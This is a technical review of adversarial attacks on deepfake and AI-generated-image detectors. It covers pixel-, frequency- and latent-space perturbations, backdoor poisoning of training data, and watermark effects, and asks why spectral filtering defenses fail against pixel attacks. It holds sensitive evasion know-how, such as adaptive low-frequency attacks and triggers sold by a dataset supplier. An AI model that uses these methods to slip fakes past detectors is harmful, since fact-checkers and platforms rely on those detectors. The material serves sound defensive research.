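# Why a defense against one kind of perturbation can fail against another: spectral filtering and pixel-space attacks on forensic detectors

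## Forensic detectors, spectral filters and how robustness is measured

A forensic detector is a model that scores an image, video or recording as authentic or as the product of AI generation or editing. Online platforms use such detectors to find fakes among uploaded files, but an uploader can alter a file slightly so that the detector gives the wrong verdict. Many of the defenses researchers have developed against this work on the file's spectrum, which describes how much of an image consists of broad, gradual variation and how much of fine detail. An attacker can ignore the spectrum and change pixel values directly. The question is whether a detector hardened against changes to its input's spectrum also withstands changes to its pixels, and what that depends on.

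### What a detector takes in and puts out

Some detectors take a single image or video frame as input, and others take a sequence of frames. Le, Kim and colleagues (2024) reviewed 51 face deepfake detectors in *SoK* and found the two designs about equally common. They sorted the cues that detectors use into spatial cues (odd texture, lighting or blending within a frame), temporal cues (inconsistencies between frames), frequency cues, and special cues such as a mismatch between lips and voice. Most of the 51 detectors used spatial cues, alone or combined with others, and only two used frequency cues alone.

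A detector gives each clip a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. In *CivicBench*, a benchmark of AI-generated political video, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) write the rule as s(x) ≥ τ, meaning that the detector flags clip x when its score s(x) reaches the threshold τ. They set τ so that the detector flags 5% of real clips, since a fact-checker can follow up only a few false alarms. A threshold set on one collection of clips may not keep the same false-alarm rate on another. Published detectors with a 5% target set in training flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of the real political clips, even though the clips had not been attacked.

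An attacker can exploit either kind of error. Cakiroglu and colleagues call it evasion when someone alters a fake so that it passes as real, and framing when someone alters real footage so that the detector flags it.

### The Fourier transform and the low-pass filter

A computer stores a grayscale image as a grid of brightness values. The Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of wave patterns, which one can picture as soft stripes of different widths and directions. Wide stripes are low frequencies and carry the large areas of light and shade. Narrow stripes are high frequencies and carry edges, texture and noise. For an image I of M by N pixels, the coefficient of the wave with frequencies u and v is

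F(u,v) = Σ I(x,y) · e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N)),

where the sum runs over all pixels (x,y). Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, the strength of that wave, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the stripes lie. The transform loses nothing, and its inverse returns the original image. The cosine transform, which many detectors use instead, does much the same with real numbers.

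The same mathematics applies to changes over time. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, divide a face into 64 patches and transform the brightness of each patch over 16 consecutive frames. They describe amplitude as reflecting factors such as lighting shifts and compression, and phase as encoding the order of movements such as blinking. "Frequency" in their work therefore means how quickly brightness changes from frame to frame, whereas in most work on still images it means how fine a spatial pattern is.

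An image can be described by its pixels or by its Fourier coefficients. Changing one pixel slightly changes every coefficient, and changing one coefficient changes pixels across the whole image. Pixel-space and frequency-domain attacks differ in their perturbation domain, the representation in which the attacker makes the change and limits its size.

A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and discards the rest. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, use the simplest version, the ideal filter. They shift the spectrum so that the lowest frequency sits at its center (u₀,v₀), and lay a circular mask of radius r₀ over it:

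m(u,v) = 1 if √((u−u₀)² + (v−v₀)²) ≤ r₀, and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the spectrum by m and transforming back gives the low-frequency image. Doing the same with 1 − m gives the high-frequency remainder, and the two add up to the original. The frequencies inside the circle are the pass band. Practical filters such as Gaussian blur attenuate frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off at a sharp edge.

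Such filters remove detail from the image. When Liu and colleagues applied a smoother low-pass filter to generated faces, similarity to the original (where 1 means identical) was 0.961 with a wide pass band and 0.721 with a narrow one. The filters are also linear, so if an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, filtering x + δ gives the filtered x plus the filtered δ. The filter removes the part of δ outside the pass band, and the part inside reaches the detector at full strength.

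### Why generators leave traces, often at high frequencies

In photographs, spectral power falls roughly as a fixed power of frequency. Generated images depart from this pattern, and the difference is a forensic trace, a statistical residue that a detector relies on. Early explanations concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. GANs build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small array of numbers, and Durall and colleagues found that these steps distort the spectrum. As *Image Generation Models* (2026) recounts, they reduced each image's spectrum to a single curve and trained a classifier on the curves. The distortion can appear as spikes or a checkerboard in the spectrum, according to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), and diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, sometimes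 leave fainter versions. Ordinary compression, blurring and resizing can weaken or erase such low-level artifacts.

A newer explanation, from *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of generator. It is based on the nonlinear functions between the layers of a neural network. A linear layer can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present, but a nonlinear function can create new ones. Squaring cos(kt), for instance, gives ½ + ½cos(2kt), which contains a wave of twice the frequency. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a polynomial of degree d raises the highest frequency in a signal from M to dM, and a stack of layers repeats the step. The result is a small upturn at the very end of the spectrum, where a photograph's curve keeps falling. They observed it in GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive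 models, which generate an image piece by piece. The proof concerns a simplified network without upsampling or attention, but an experiment supports it. Removing the nonlinear functions from a widely used image decoder almost eliminated the upturn.

Generators differ in how they distort high frequencies. Li and colleagues found that some produce too much energy in the upper band and others too little, and *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that diffusion images lack the high-frequency clusters typical of GANs. Traces also occur at lower frequencies. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) gave a simple classifier a random subset of about 6% of an image's frequency components, and it still detected fakes well. A random subset of pixels did not work nearly as well. Still, in the GAN images that Liu and colleagues measured, the gap between real and fake generally widens toward high frequencies,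 and detectors tend to rely on that gap.

### Four spectral defenses

The most direct spectral defense filters the input, removing or weakening chosen frequency bands before detection. Gaussian blur is a common choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, combine it with random cropping and flipping, and treat a large change in the detector's output as a sign of attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early work on cleaning inputs for image classifiers in general, states that any such step must undo the perturbation in attacked inputs and leave the model's predictions on legitimate inputs largely unchanged. These conditions conflict for a forensic detector, because a filter that removes high-frequency perturbations also removes high-frequency forensic traces.

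Spectrum alignment rescales frequency bands instead of discarding them. Liu and colleagues fit the power law to real images and to fakes, then rescale a fake's amplitudes above a set frequency to match the real curve. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, then reduces the remaining differences; it is trained only on real images. In the most thorough versions of the defense, every image goes through this process both when the detector is trained and when it is used, so the detector has to learn differences that survive alignment. The same process makes fakes harder for other detectors to catch, and Liu and colleagues also present it as an attack.

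Hooda and colleagues instead divide the frequencies among several models. Their system, D4, ranks frequencies by how useful they are to an attacker and assigns them to the models in turn, so that no model gets all the most vulnerable ones. Each model receives only its own frequencies, with the rest set to zero, and the models vote. Because the models share no frequencies, an attacker can't fool all of them by changing just one. Hooda and colleagues show that, for n similar models, when a single "fake" vote is enough to flag an image, the number of independent directions in which an attack can succeed may shrink by a factor of n, or n² if the attacker must keep the change to each pixel within a limit.

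A detector can also train on spectral perturbations. In SpInShield, a system by Gu and colleagues, a small network searches for the most damaging changes to a clip's temporal amplitudes without changing the phase. The detector learns to classify the original and altered clips the same way, which also partly protected it against a pixel attack. The small network is used only during training, and afterwards the detector receives ordinary video.

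Of these methods, only removing or weakening bands before detection is strictly filtering. Alignment rescales the spectrum, D4 as a whole still covers all of it, and SpInShield leaves the input unchanged. A good result for any of these three is not evidence that a low-pass filter would work as well. Some detectors also contain a filter for purposes other than defense. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes one such detector, HFI, which judges an image by how accurately a generator's autoencoder can rebuild it. HFI repeats the test on a blurred copy and subtracts the result to isolate the contribution of fine detail.

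### Pixel limits, attacks and measures

An ordinary digital image stores each color value as a whole number of gray levels from 0 to 255. A pixel-space attack usually limits the change to any one value to at most ε. A limit of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four gray levels in either direction, which is hard to see. An input that stays within the limit and causes the model to make a mistake is an adversarial example. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes all pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the detector's error. After each step, it moves any value that exceeds the limit back within it.

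With perturbations of only one gray level, Cakiroglu and colleagues cut the share of generated clips flagged to at most 4.5% for each of six published video detectors, and made four of them flag nearly every attacked real clip. They explain this by comparing a clip's margin, how far its score lies from the threshold, with an attack's reach, how far it can move the score. The verdict flips when the reach exceeds the margin. For one detector, STREAM, a typical fake had a margin equivalent to only 0.08 gray levels, less than the smallest change a stored pixel can undergo.

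Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly, while clean accuracy is the share for untouched inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that CNNSpot, a widely used image detector, has a clean accuracy of 99.89% but a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD at 8/255. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked examples with their correct labels. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on CNNSpot, robust accuracy rose to 49.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 50.63%, so the detector was performing at about chance level. A robust accuracy near 50% can therefore reflect either a partial defense or none, and clean accuracy is needed to tell which. Adversarial training does not seem bound to fail this way. Cakiroglu and colleagues started from an image encoder already trained on attacked pictures and trained it further on attacked video.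 Their detector flagged 77.9% of fakes without an attack and 66.8% under an attack of two gray levels.

Many studies instead report AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random authentic item. Chance is 50%, and a value below that means the detector tends to rank fakes as more authentic than real items. AUC needs no threshold, so Demchenko and colleagues use it for detectors that come without one. For the same reason, it can make a detector look better than it is at a given threshold. STREAM had an AUC of 71.4% on untouched political clips, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it flagged only 30.9% of the fakes. An AUC of 65% is not directly comparable to a robust accuracy of 65%.

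All these numbers depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the change on another model and reuses it on the target. Demchenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlini and Farid in which a transferred attack reduced a detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22. Other attackers have only the scores or verdicts that the target returns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly has separate headings for white-box evasion, black-box evasion (without access to the model's internals) and transferability.

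An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. *Feature Squeezing* gives an example for a defense that rounds every pixel to black or white. An attacker can submit a picture whose pixel values are all 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain gray to a person but which rounding turns into any black-and-white image the attacker chooses. An attack can be white-box with respect to the detector and still not be adaptive, if the attacker computes it without the filter in front of the detector. Zhang and colleagues consider adaptive tests essential for a credible defense.

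Research findings support three different accounts of when a defense against one kind of perturbation also protects against another. The first is that a defense works only against perturbations in the domain it was built for, so a spectral defense should do little against pixel changes. The second is that pixel and frequency attacks exploit the same weakness, a reliance on fragile high-frequency traces, so reducing this reliance should help against both. The third is that the attacker's knowledge matters more than the domain, so a defense that stops a transferred attack may fail in any domain once the attacker designs the perturbation with that defense in mind.

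## Five kinds of perturbation that reach a detector

Whether protection against one kind of perturbation carries over to another depends partly on how the kinds are classified. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (Juefei-Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the ways of evading detectors into three groups: adversarial noise, removal of traces from the spectrum, and reconstruction of the whole image by a filter or a generative model. This scheme leaves out tampering with a detector's training data and the watermarks that companies now add to generated media. It also has no separate group for changes to a generator's latent code. Five kinds cover all of these: pixel-space changes, frequency-domain changes, latent-space changes, backdoors, and watermarks.

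### Changes to pixels, frequencies and latent codes

A pixel-space attack starts from a finished image x. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and submits

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and p determines how it is measured. For p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any one color value. For p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and for p = 0, it is the number of values that change. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, give the example of a pixel that goes from black to white. Its three color values each rise from 0 to 1, so the change has size 3 for p = 0, √3 for p = 2, and 1, the largest possible, for p = ∞. Most work on deepfake detectors uses p = ∞, and *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026)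 gives 2/255 and 8/255 as common limits.

Two pixel-space attacks can differ greatly. Carlini and Farid also placed a visible square of noise over 1% of the picture, which changes a few values a lot, whereas faint noise over the whole picture changes many values slightly. There is no particular reason to expect a defense against the faint noise to work against the square.

PGD uses the gradient of the detector's score to set the direction of each step. An attacker can compute this gradient from the target or a substitute model, or estimate it from the target's outputs. A pixel-space attack breaks the assumption that images that look the same get the same verdict. Some of the perturbations that Carlini and Farid computed against CNNSpot were so small that saving the image as an ordinary file rounded them away. When they allowed changes of one gray level, altering 1% of the pixels was enough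 to get half of the fakes classified as real, and altering just under 7% got half of the real images classified as fake.

A low-pass filter also depends on the harmful part of δ lying outside the pass band, which the limit on δ does not ensure. For example, brightening every pixel by ε satisfies the p = ∞ limit, and the change consists entirely of the lowest frequency, so the filter lets all of it through. Uniform brightening would rarely fool a detector, but it shows that a limit on pixel values leaves the attacker free to choose the frequencies.

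In a frequency-domain attack, the attacker changes the coefficients of a transform T, usually the Fourier or cosine transform, and converts the result back to pixels:

x′ = T⁻¹(T(x) + η), with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The limit now applies to η, the change in the coefficients. Since T is linear, x′ also equals x + T⁻¹(η), so every frequency-domain attack also adds a perturbation to the pixels. But when p = 0, changing one coefficient counts as a single change, even though it alters thousands of pixels. The size of the pixel changes in gray levels depends on the transform and the norm.

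Some frequency-domain changes require no access to a detector. For example, the spectrum alignment of Liu and colleagues needs a model of what real spectra look like. Juefei-Xu and colleagues also describe several generators whose developers added a training penalty for unrealistic spectra. In one case, making the spectra more realistic also improved the images, so a trace can disappear because someone wanted better images. Both kinds of change break the assumption that fakes keep the spectral traces a detector was built to rely on.

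A latent-space attack takes place before the image exists. A generator G turns a latent code z, a list of numbers, into a picture, and the attacker changes the code:

x′ = G(z + δ).

An attacker can limit the norm of δ here too, but may not need to. Carlini and Farid worked with StyleGAN, a face generator that takes one code for broad attributes such as pose and another for fine ones such as freckles. They searched for a single setting of the fine code that would make any generated face pass as real, and the setting they found lowered CNNSpot's AUC from 0.99 to 0.17. They stated no limit on how far the new code could be from the old one, and relied on the generator to keep the faces plausible. This attack suits someone who needs a convincing profile picture and does not care which face it shows.

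The attacker needs the generator and, in that experiment, full access to the detector. *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (2024) contrasts the second requirement with its own attack, which also avoids adding noise but does not require full access. Latent-space attacks cause problems for any defense that cleans its input, because such a defense assumes that an attacked image is a clean image plus something removable. If the attacker has changed the freckles, the change is part of the face, and there is no clean original to recover.

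### Backdoors and watermarks

A backdoor begins in the training data. Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, define it for deepfake detectors as follows. From a training set D of N images, the attacker takes a small subset Dₛ of n images, all real or all fake. To each image xᵢ in it the attacker adds a trigger δᵢ, and gives the result a chosen label y*:

Dₚ = {(xᵢ + δᵢ, y*)}, and the detector trains on D′ = (D \ Dₛ) ∪ Dₚ.

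The trained detector behaves normally on ordinary images but returns y* when an image contains the trigger. The size of such an attack has two measures, the visibility of the trigger and the poisoned share of the data, which *Real is not True* (2024) writes as r = |Dₚ| / |D′|. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in their main experiments.

In a dirty-label attack, the label y* is false, for example a fake face labeled "real". A person checking the data might not notice, because good fakes look real. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. This makes the attack harder to spot but also harder to carry out, because the detector can learn the right answer from genuine forensic traces without learning the trigger.

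Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small part of the training data but knows nothing about the model or how its developers train it. The obvious candidate is a dataset supplier, which could sell the trigger to people who want their fakes to pass as real. The buyers wouldn't need access to the detector either. Adversarial training and input filters normally assume that the detector has learned a sound rule but is too sensitive. A backdoor breaks that assumption because it puts a wrong rule in the trained weights.

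For this reason Yuan and colleagues consider backdoors more serious than test-time attacks, which they say preprocessing can easily remove. They are too optimistic about preprocessing, since Carlini and Farid report that images they had altered by one gray level could still fool CNNSpot after JPEG compression, even though its developers had trained it on compressed and blurred images.

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies where a file came from and that a matching decoder can read. In its simplest form,

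x_w = x + w.

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, write the watermarked image more generally as x_w = En(x, w), where w is now the message and the encoder En fits the signal to the picture. The signal must be too faint for people to notice but strong enough for the decoder to recover after compression or similar damage. A watermark may reach a detector without any adversary. Chatterbox, an open-source speech generator from Resemble AI, watermarks every clip it produces (Müller and Debus, 2026, *The Watermark Shortcut*).

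Watermarks can still affect a detector at test time, when a mark may overlap with the forensic traces and hide them. Wu and colleagues suggest this is why three watermarks made three image detectors miss more fakes in their tests. Without the watermarks, the detectors already missed between 47% and 79% of the fakes. In audio, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that error rates rise as more of the recordings carry marks (*The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, 2025). *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that one speech detector's error rate rose from 2.86% to 29.33%, measured at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent.

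The other effect arises in training. If the fakes in the training data carry a watermark and the real recordings do not, the detector can learn to treat the mark as the sign of a fake. Müller and Debus found that such a detector misses many fakes when the mark is gone and flags real voices when someone adds it. A person can then exploit the detector with ordinary watermarking software, without computing a gradient. Their detector trained on unmarked speech hardly reacted to watermarks, so the test-time effect seems to vary with the detector and the mark.

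| Kind | What changes | Limit on size | When it acts | Access needed | Assumption it breaks | Defense usually offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space | Pixel values: x + δ | Norm of δ, often 2/255 or 8/255 per value | Test time | The detector's gradients or answers, or a substitute model | Images that look alike get the same verdict | Adversarial training; cleaning the input |
| Frequency-domain | Transform coefficients: T⁻¹(T(x) + η) | Norm of η, or closeness to real spectra | Test time | As for pixels; no detector needed for spectrum alignment | Fakes keep their spectral traces | Spectrum alignment; training on spectral perturbations |
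| Latent-space | The generator's code: G(z + δ) | Norm of δ, or only the realism of the result | Test time, before the image exists | The generator, plus a detector or a substitute | A clean original lies beneath the attack | Training on images from altered codes |
| Backdoor | Training examples and sometimes their labels; later, a trigger in the input | Poisoned share of the data; visibility of the trigger | Training, then test time | Part of the training data | The detector learned from sound data | Screening the data; searching the model for triggers |
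| Watermark | A hidden signal: x + w | Too faint to notice, strong enough to decode | Training, test time or both | None to the detector | Marks have no bearing on the verdict | Marking both real and fake training examples |

### How the kinds overlap

The rows of the table classify perturbations by different properties. "Pixel-space", "frequency-domain" and "latent-space" refer to where someone makes the change. "Backdoor" refers to when the attack begins, and "watermark" describes the signal's purpose. One perturbation can therefore belong in several rows.

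The detector receives only pixels, so a latent-space change reaches it as the pixel difference G(z + δ) − G(z). That difference may be far larger than 8/255 at many pixels, so a defense that withstands small pixel changes is not guaranteed to withstand it. Backdoors can use any of the three places. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) describes triggers made in a generator's latent space, including unusual facial features, for an attacker who has no knowledge of the detector. *FreqDoor* (2026) places its trigger in a narrow band of frequencies. It targets vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, but the definition of a backdoor does not limit such triggers to those models. A watermark can also serve as a trigger, and Müller and Debus cite two studies that used one this way in audio models.

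For a spectral defense, these overlaps matter more than the names. A low-pass filter in front of a poisoned detector would block a trigger that lies wholly in the discarded band but let a low-frequency trigger through. In both cases, the detector would still contain the backdoor. To tell whether filtering helps against a backdoor attack, one has to know which frequencies contain the trigger's energy.

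A watermark can help a detector using nearly the same mathematics as an attack. Wu and colleagues describe an ordinary attack as a search for the perturbation that maximizes the detector's error. Their system, AdvMark, searches for a watermark that minimizes that error, so that the detector is more likely to classify marked fakes as fake and marked photographs as real. It adds terms to the objective that keep the picture similar to the original and the mark readable. AdvMark leaves the detector unchanged and deliberately uses the same sensitivity that an attacker would exploit.

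Some edits fit none of the five rows well. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, consider recompression, slight warping, color shifts and "regraining", which means removing an image's noise and adding new grain. All of these change pixels without keeping each change within a small limit, and several also change the spectrum. Their detector performed worst on regraining, although they had trained it on the most damaging of several edits to each picture. Such edits can also take little effort. Carlini and Farid note that resizing, cropping or recompressing fakes often lowers the share that a detector catches by more than ten percentage points. They argue that a real adversary has no reason to keep to imperceptible perturbations, and that researchers study imperceptible ones because they are a hard case for the attacker.

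### Attacks that combine pixels and frequencies

By 2022 many face-forgery detectors used frequency information, but most attacks on them still changed pixels. In *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022) changed cosine coefficients instead of pixels. They limited how much the coefficients could change and scaled the change for each frequency band, because an image has far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. They also built a hybrid attack that alternates between the pixel and frequency domains, starting each step from the result of the last.

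The tests covered three detectors that work from pixels and two that use frequency information, F3-Net and LRL. An attack succeeded if a fake face that the detector had flagged then passed as real. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the hybrid attack succeeded on faces from the DFDC collection in 77.5% to 97.1% of cases against the three pixel-based detectors, 98.7% against F3-Net and 100% against LRL.

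In the same experiment, PGD, which changes only pixels, succeeded in 97.6% of cases against F3-Net and 100% against LRL. On a second dataset, FaceForensics++, PGD again came within two percentage points of the hybrid attack against both detectors. Frequency features thus did not protect these detectors from pixel changes. This is expected when the attacker can compute gradients through the whole detector, including its cosine transform. Carlini and Farid found something similar in 2020 with a classifier built on frequency analysis. Changing half of the pixels by one gray level reduced the share of one generator's fakes that it caught from 99% to 0%. Neither experiment tested a spectral defense, however. F3-Net and LRL use frequencies to find fakes and were not designed to resist attacks.

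Combining the domains helped more in transferred attacks. Jia and colleagues made perturbations on a ResNet-50 detector and tried them on two other pixel-based detectors, using FaceForensics++:

- The pixel attack succeeded in 3.9% and 2.3% of cases.
- The frequency attack succeeded in 14.5% and 15.9%, although on ResNet-50 itself it did much worse than the pixel attack, with 29.3% against 60.2%.
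- The hybrid attack reached 41.4% and 49.6%.
- Simply adding the two perturbations together gave only 7.7% and 12.1%.

The advantage depended heavily on which detector the perturbations were made on. Hybrid perturbations made on the other two detectors transferred in at most 22.7% of cases, and often in fewer than 3%. The pixel limit for the comparison attacks was also large by present standards, at 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 gray levels.

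Jia and colleagues also restricted the frequency part of the hybrid attack to one band at a time, while keeping the pixel part active. On ResNet-50, the pixel part by itself reached 60.2% success. Adding only low frequencies raised this to 65.2%, adding only high frequencies raised it to 61.2%, and adding all bands raised it to 65.4%. Because the pixel part was already so successful alone, the test is weak evidence about any single band. It also doesn't establish that a low-pass filter would be useless against the low-frequency version, since they didn't put a filter in front of the detector.

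More recent attacks combine the two domains in other ways. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) treats detectors' vulnerability to both spatial and frequency perturbations as a known result. In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) use frequencies only to plan the attack. They vary an image's pixels and its cosine coefficients to estimate which internal features matter to detectors in general, then search for a perturbation that disrupts those features. They limit the final change to 8/255 per pixel value, which makes this a pixel-space attack by the definitions above.

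Varying both domains gained little over varying frequencies alone. On one set of GAN images, Zhu and colleagues measured the average accuracy of six detectors, including the one on which they computed the attack. Average accuracy was 38.8% when they varied neither domain while planning the attack, 36.1% with pixels alone, 34.9% with frequencies alone and 34.4% with both. Adding pixel variation to frequency variation therefore lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. On the detector used to compute the attack, varying frequencies alone lowered accuracy slightly more than varying both.

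Backdoor researchers combine domains mainly to avoid discovery. *3S-Attack* (2025), which concerns image classifiers in general, builds a trigger from cosine coefficients typical of the target class, blends it into other pictures and limits how much the pixels change. The trigger is meant to look ordinary in the picture, in its spectrum and in the features that the classifier associates with the class, so a defender who inspects only one of these may find nothing wrong.

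## The view that a defense protects only the domain it was built for

According to the first of the three accounts, a spectral defense should do little against pixel changes, because an attacker can place a pixel change inside the filter's pass band. The filter also weakens the forensic trace, so it helps only if it weakens the attack more. For a simple detector, one can calculate exactly when this happens.

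### What a filter takes from the attacker and from the detector

A linear detector scores an image x by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results, ⟨w, x⟩ = Σ wᵢxᵢ. It flags the image if the score is above zero. Suppose a fake has the form x = c + t, where c looks authentic in every respect and t is the forensic trace, and that c adds nothing to the score, with or without a filter. The fake's unfiltered score is then ⟨w, t⟩, which we call the evidence.

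Let P be an ideal filter. For such a filter ⟨w, Px⟩ = ⟨Pw, x⟩, so filtering the image has the same effect as filtering the weights, and the evidence becomes ⟨Pw, t⟩. An attacker who adds δ changes the score by ⟨Pw, δ⟩. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging δ moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute values of Pw. Detection survives every attack within the limit if and only if

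⟨Pw, t⟩ > ε · Σ |(Pw)ᵢ|.

The left side corresponds to what Cakiroglu and colleagues call the margin, and the right side to the attack's reach. A filter usually shrinks both, and its effect depends on which shrinks more. The condition also shows that the filter turns a linear detector with weights w into one with weights Pw, which an attacker can still attack.

This example uses a row of four pixels and made-up numbers. The low frequency is a wide stripe, L = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the highest frequency that four pixels can hold is a narrow stripe, H = (1, −1, 1, −1). The detector has weights w = L + 3H = (4, −2, 2, −4), so it relies mainly on H. The trace, t = 0.01L + 0.05H, is also mostly H. The limit is ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five gray levels.

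Since ⟨L, L⟩ = ⟨H, H⟩ = 4 and ⟨L, H⟩ = 0, the evidence is 4 × (0.01 + 3 × 0.05) = 0.64. The absolute weights add up to 12, so the worst attack lowers the score by 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, and the detector still catches the fake. Filtering out H leaves only the weights L, which reduces the evidence to 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The worst attack now lowers the score by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, which is more than the evidence, so the detector misses the fake. It fails because the filter reduced the evidence by a factor of 16 but the effect of the worst attack by only a factor of 3.

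The same filter and the same weights give the opposite result if the trace is mostly low-frequency:

| Trace | Filter | Evidence | Worst attack at ε = 0.02 | Outcome | Limit at which detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01L + 0.05H | None | 0.64 | 0.24 | Caught | 0.053 |
| 0.01L + 0.05H | H removed | 0.04 | 0.08 | Missed | 0.010 |
| 0.05L + 0.01H | None | 0.32 | 0.24 | Caught | 0.027 |
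| 0.05L + 0.01H | H removed | 0.20 | 0.08 | Caught | 0.050 |

An attacker who does not know about the filter would do much worse, because the most damaging change against the unfiltered weights is −0.02H, which the filter removes completely. Even with the mostly high-frequency trace, the filtered detector would still give the fake a score of 0.04 and flag it. A test with that attack would make the defense look perfect, although the change −0.02L defeats it.

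Retraining the detector behind the filter or replacing it with a neural network would not help in the failing case. The filtered trace is 0.01L, which is only 0.01 in size at each pixel. An attacker with a limit of 0.02 can subtract it, and the filtered fake is then identical to the filtered version of c, so no detector can tell them apart. More generally, if the filtered trace Pt is no larger than ε at any pixel, an attacker who knows the trace can erase it. Real attackers can only approach this, because nobody knows exactly what a generated picture would have looked like without its trace.

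*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers in general. If a classifier's gradient must keep a margin of at least C along a direction u that carries the evidence, the gradient's size must be at least C/‖u‖ₚ. If the classifier must also ignore every change within some subspace V, the minimum rises to at least C/distₚ(u, V), where the distance measures how much of u lies outside V. A larger gradient makes the classifier more sensitive to small pixel changes. In the paper, V consists of color changes, but the frequencies that a filter discards also form a subspace. The proof covers 1 < p < ∞, which excludes the usual pixel limit, p = ∞. The four-pixel example is only an analogue for that case.

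### Why forensic detectors have more to lose

To decide whether a picture shows a dog or a bus, an object classifier mostly needs large shapes. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) put a low-pass filter in front of two object classifiers without retraining them. Accuracy on unattacked images fell noticeably, from 96.7% to 89% for one network and from 95.6% to 85.5% for the other, but most of the evidence for the object survived the filtering.

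Forensic traces, by contrast, are often in the high frequencies that such a filter removes. A detector that relies on them resembles the cases in the first two rows of the table, while an object classifier is closer to those in the last two. Purification, which rebuilds an image to clean it, can destroy these traces in the same way.

The size of the evidence also matters. The difference between a dog and a bus covers large areas and many gray levels, so an attacker limited to 8/255 cannot remove it. People still recognize the dog after the attack, so a classifier that withstands it must be possible, even if it is hard to train. A forensic trace can be smaller than 8/255 everywhere, and once a filter has removed its strongest part, an attacker may be able to remove the rest. Some traces also occur at lower frequencies, so how much a detector loses depends on which traces it uses.

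### Early JPEG defenses and low-frequency perturbations

Researchers working on object classifiers tried spectral defenses before those working on deepfakes did, and had found limits to these defenses by 2018. JPEG compression, a popular choice, divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, applies a cosine transform to each, and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, compared this to selective blurring and used it to clean attacked pictures of objects and traffic signs. Stronger compression made the attacks less successful up to a point, after which their success rose again. Das and colleagues thought damage from the compression itself might explain the rise.

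The group extended the idea in *SHIELD* (2018), which compresses each block by a randomly chosen amount and lets several models, each trained on compressed images, vote on the result. They reported that their compression defenses eliminated up to 94% of attacks by someone without access to the model, and up to 98% by someone who knew the model but not the defense. They explained that attacks are not designed to preserve an image's spectrum and so tend to add high frequencies, which JPEG removes. That was true of the attacks they tested, but a limit on pixel changes does not force every attack to add high frequencies.

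Shaham and colleagues presented the alternative in the same year, an attack that changes only the components a filter keeps. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) assumed an attacker who sees only the model's decisions and knows neither the model nor the defense. They restricted an existing attack to low frequencies and compared it with the original, which searches all pixel changes. Against both JPEG compression and rounding every color value to 3 bits (eight levels), the original attack made no progress in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared change per pixel to about 0.001, the threshold below which they counted a perturbation as imperceptible.

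This is good evidence for the domain view, because changing the frequencies was enough to defeat the defense. The attacker did not need to know which defense was in place, but did have indirect information about it from thousands of the defended model's verdicts. The result also shows that an attack can work well using only low frequencies. With full access to an undefended model, Guo and colleagues restricted a strong attack to low frequencies that made up 1/64 of the image's dimensions, and it still succeeded on every image. The average squared change was about two and a half times as large as without the restriction.

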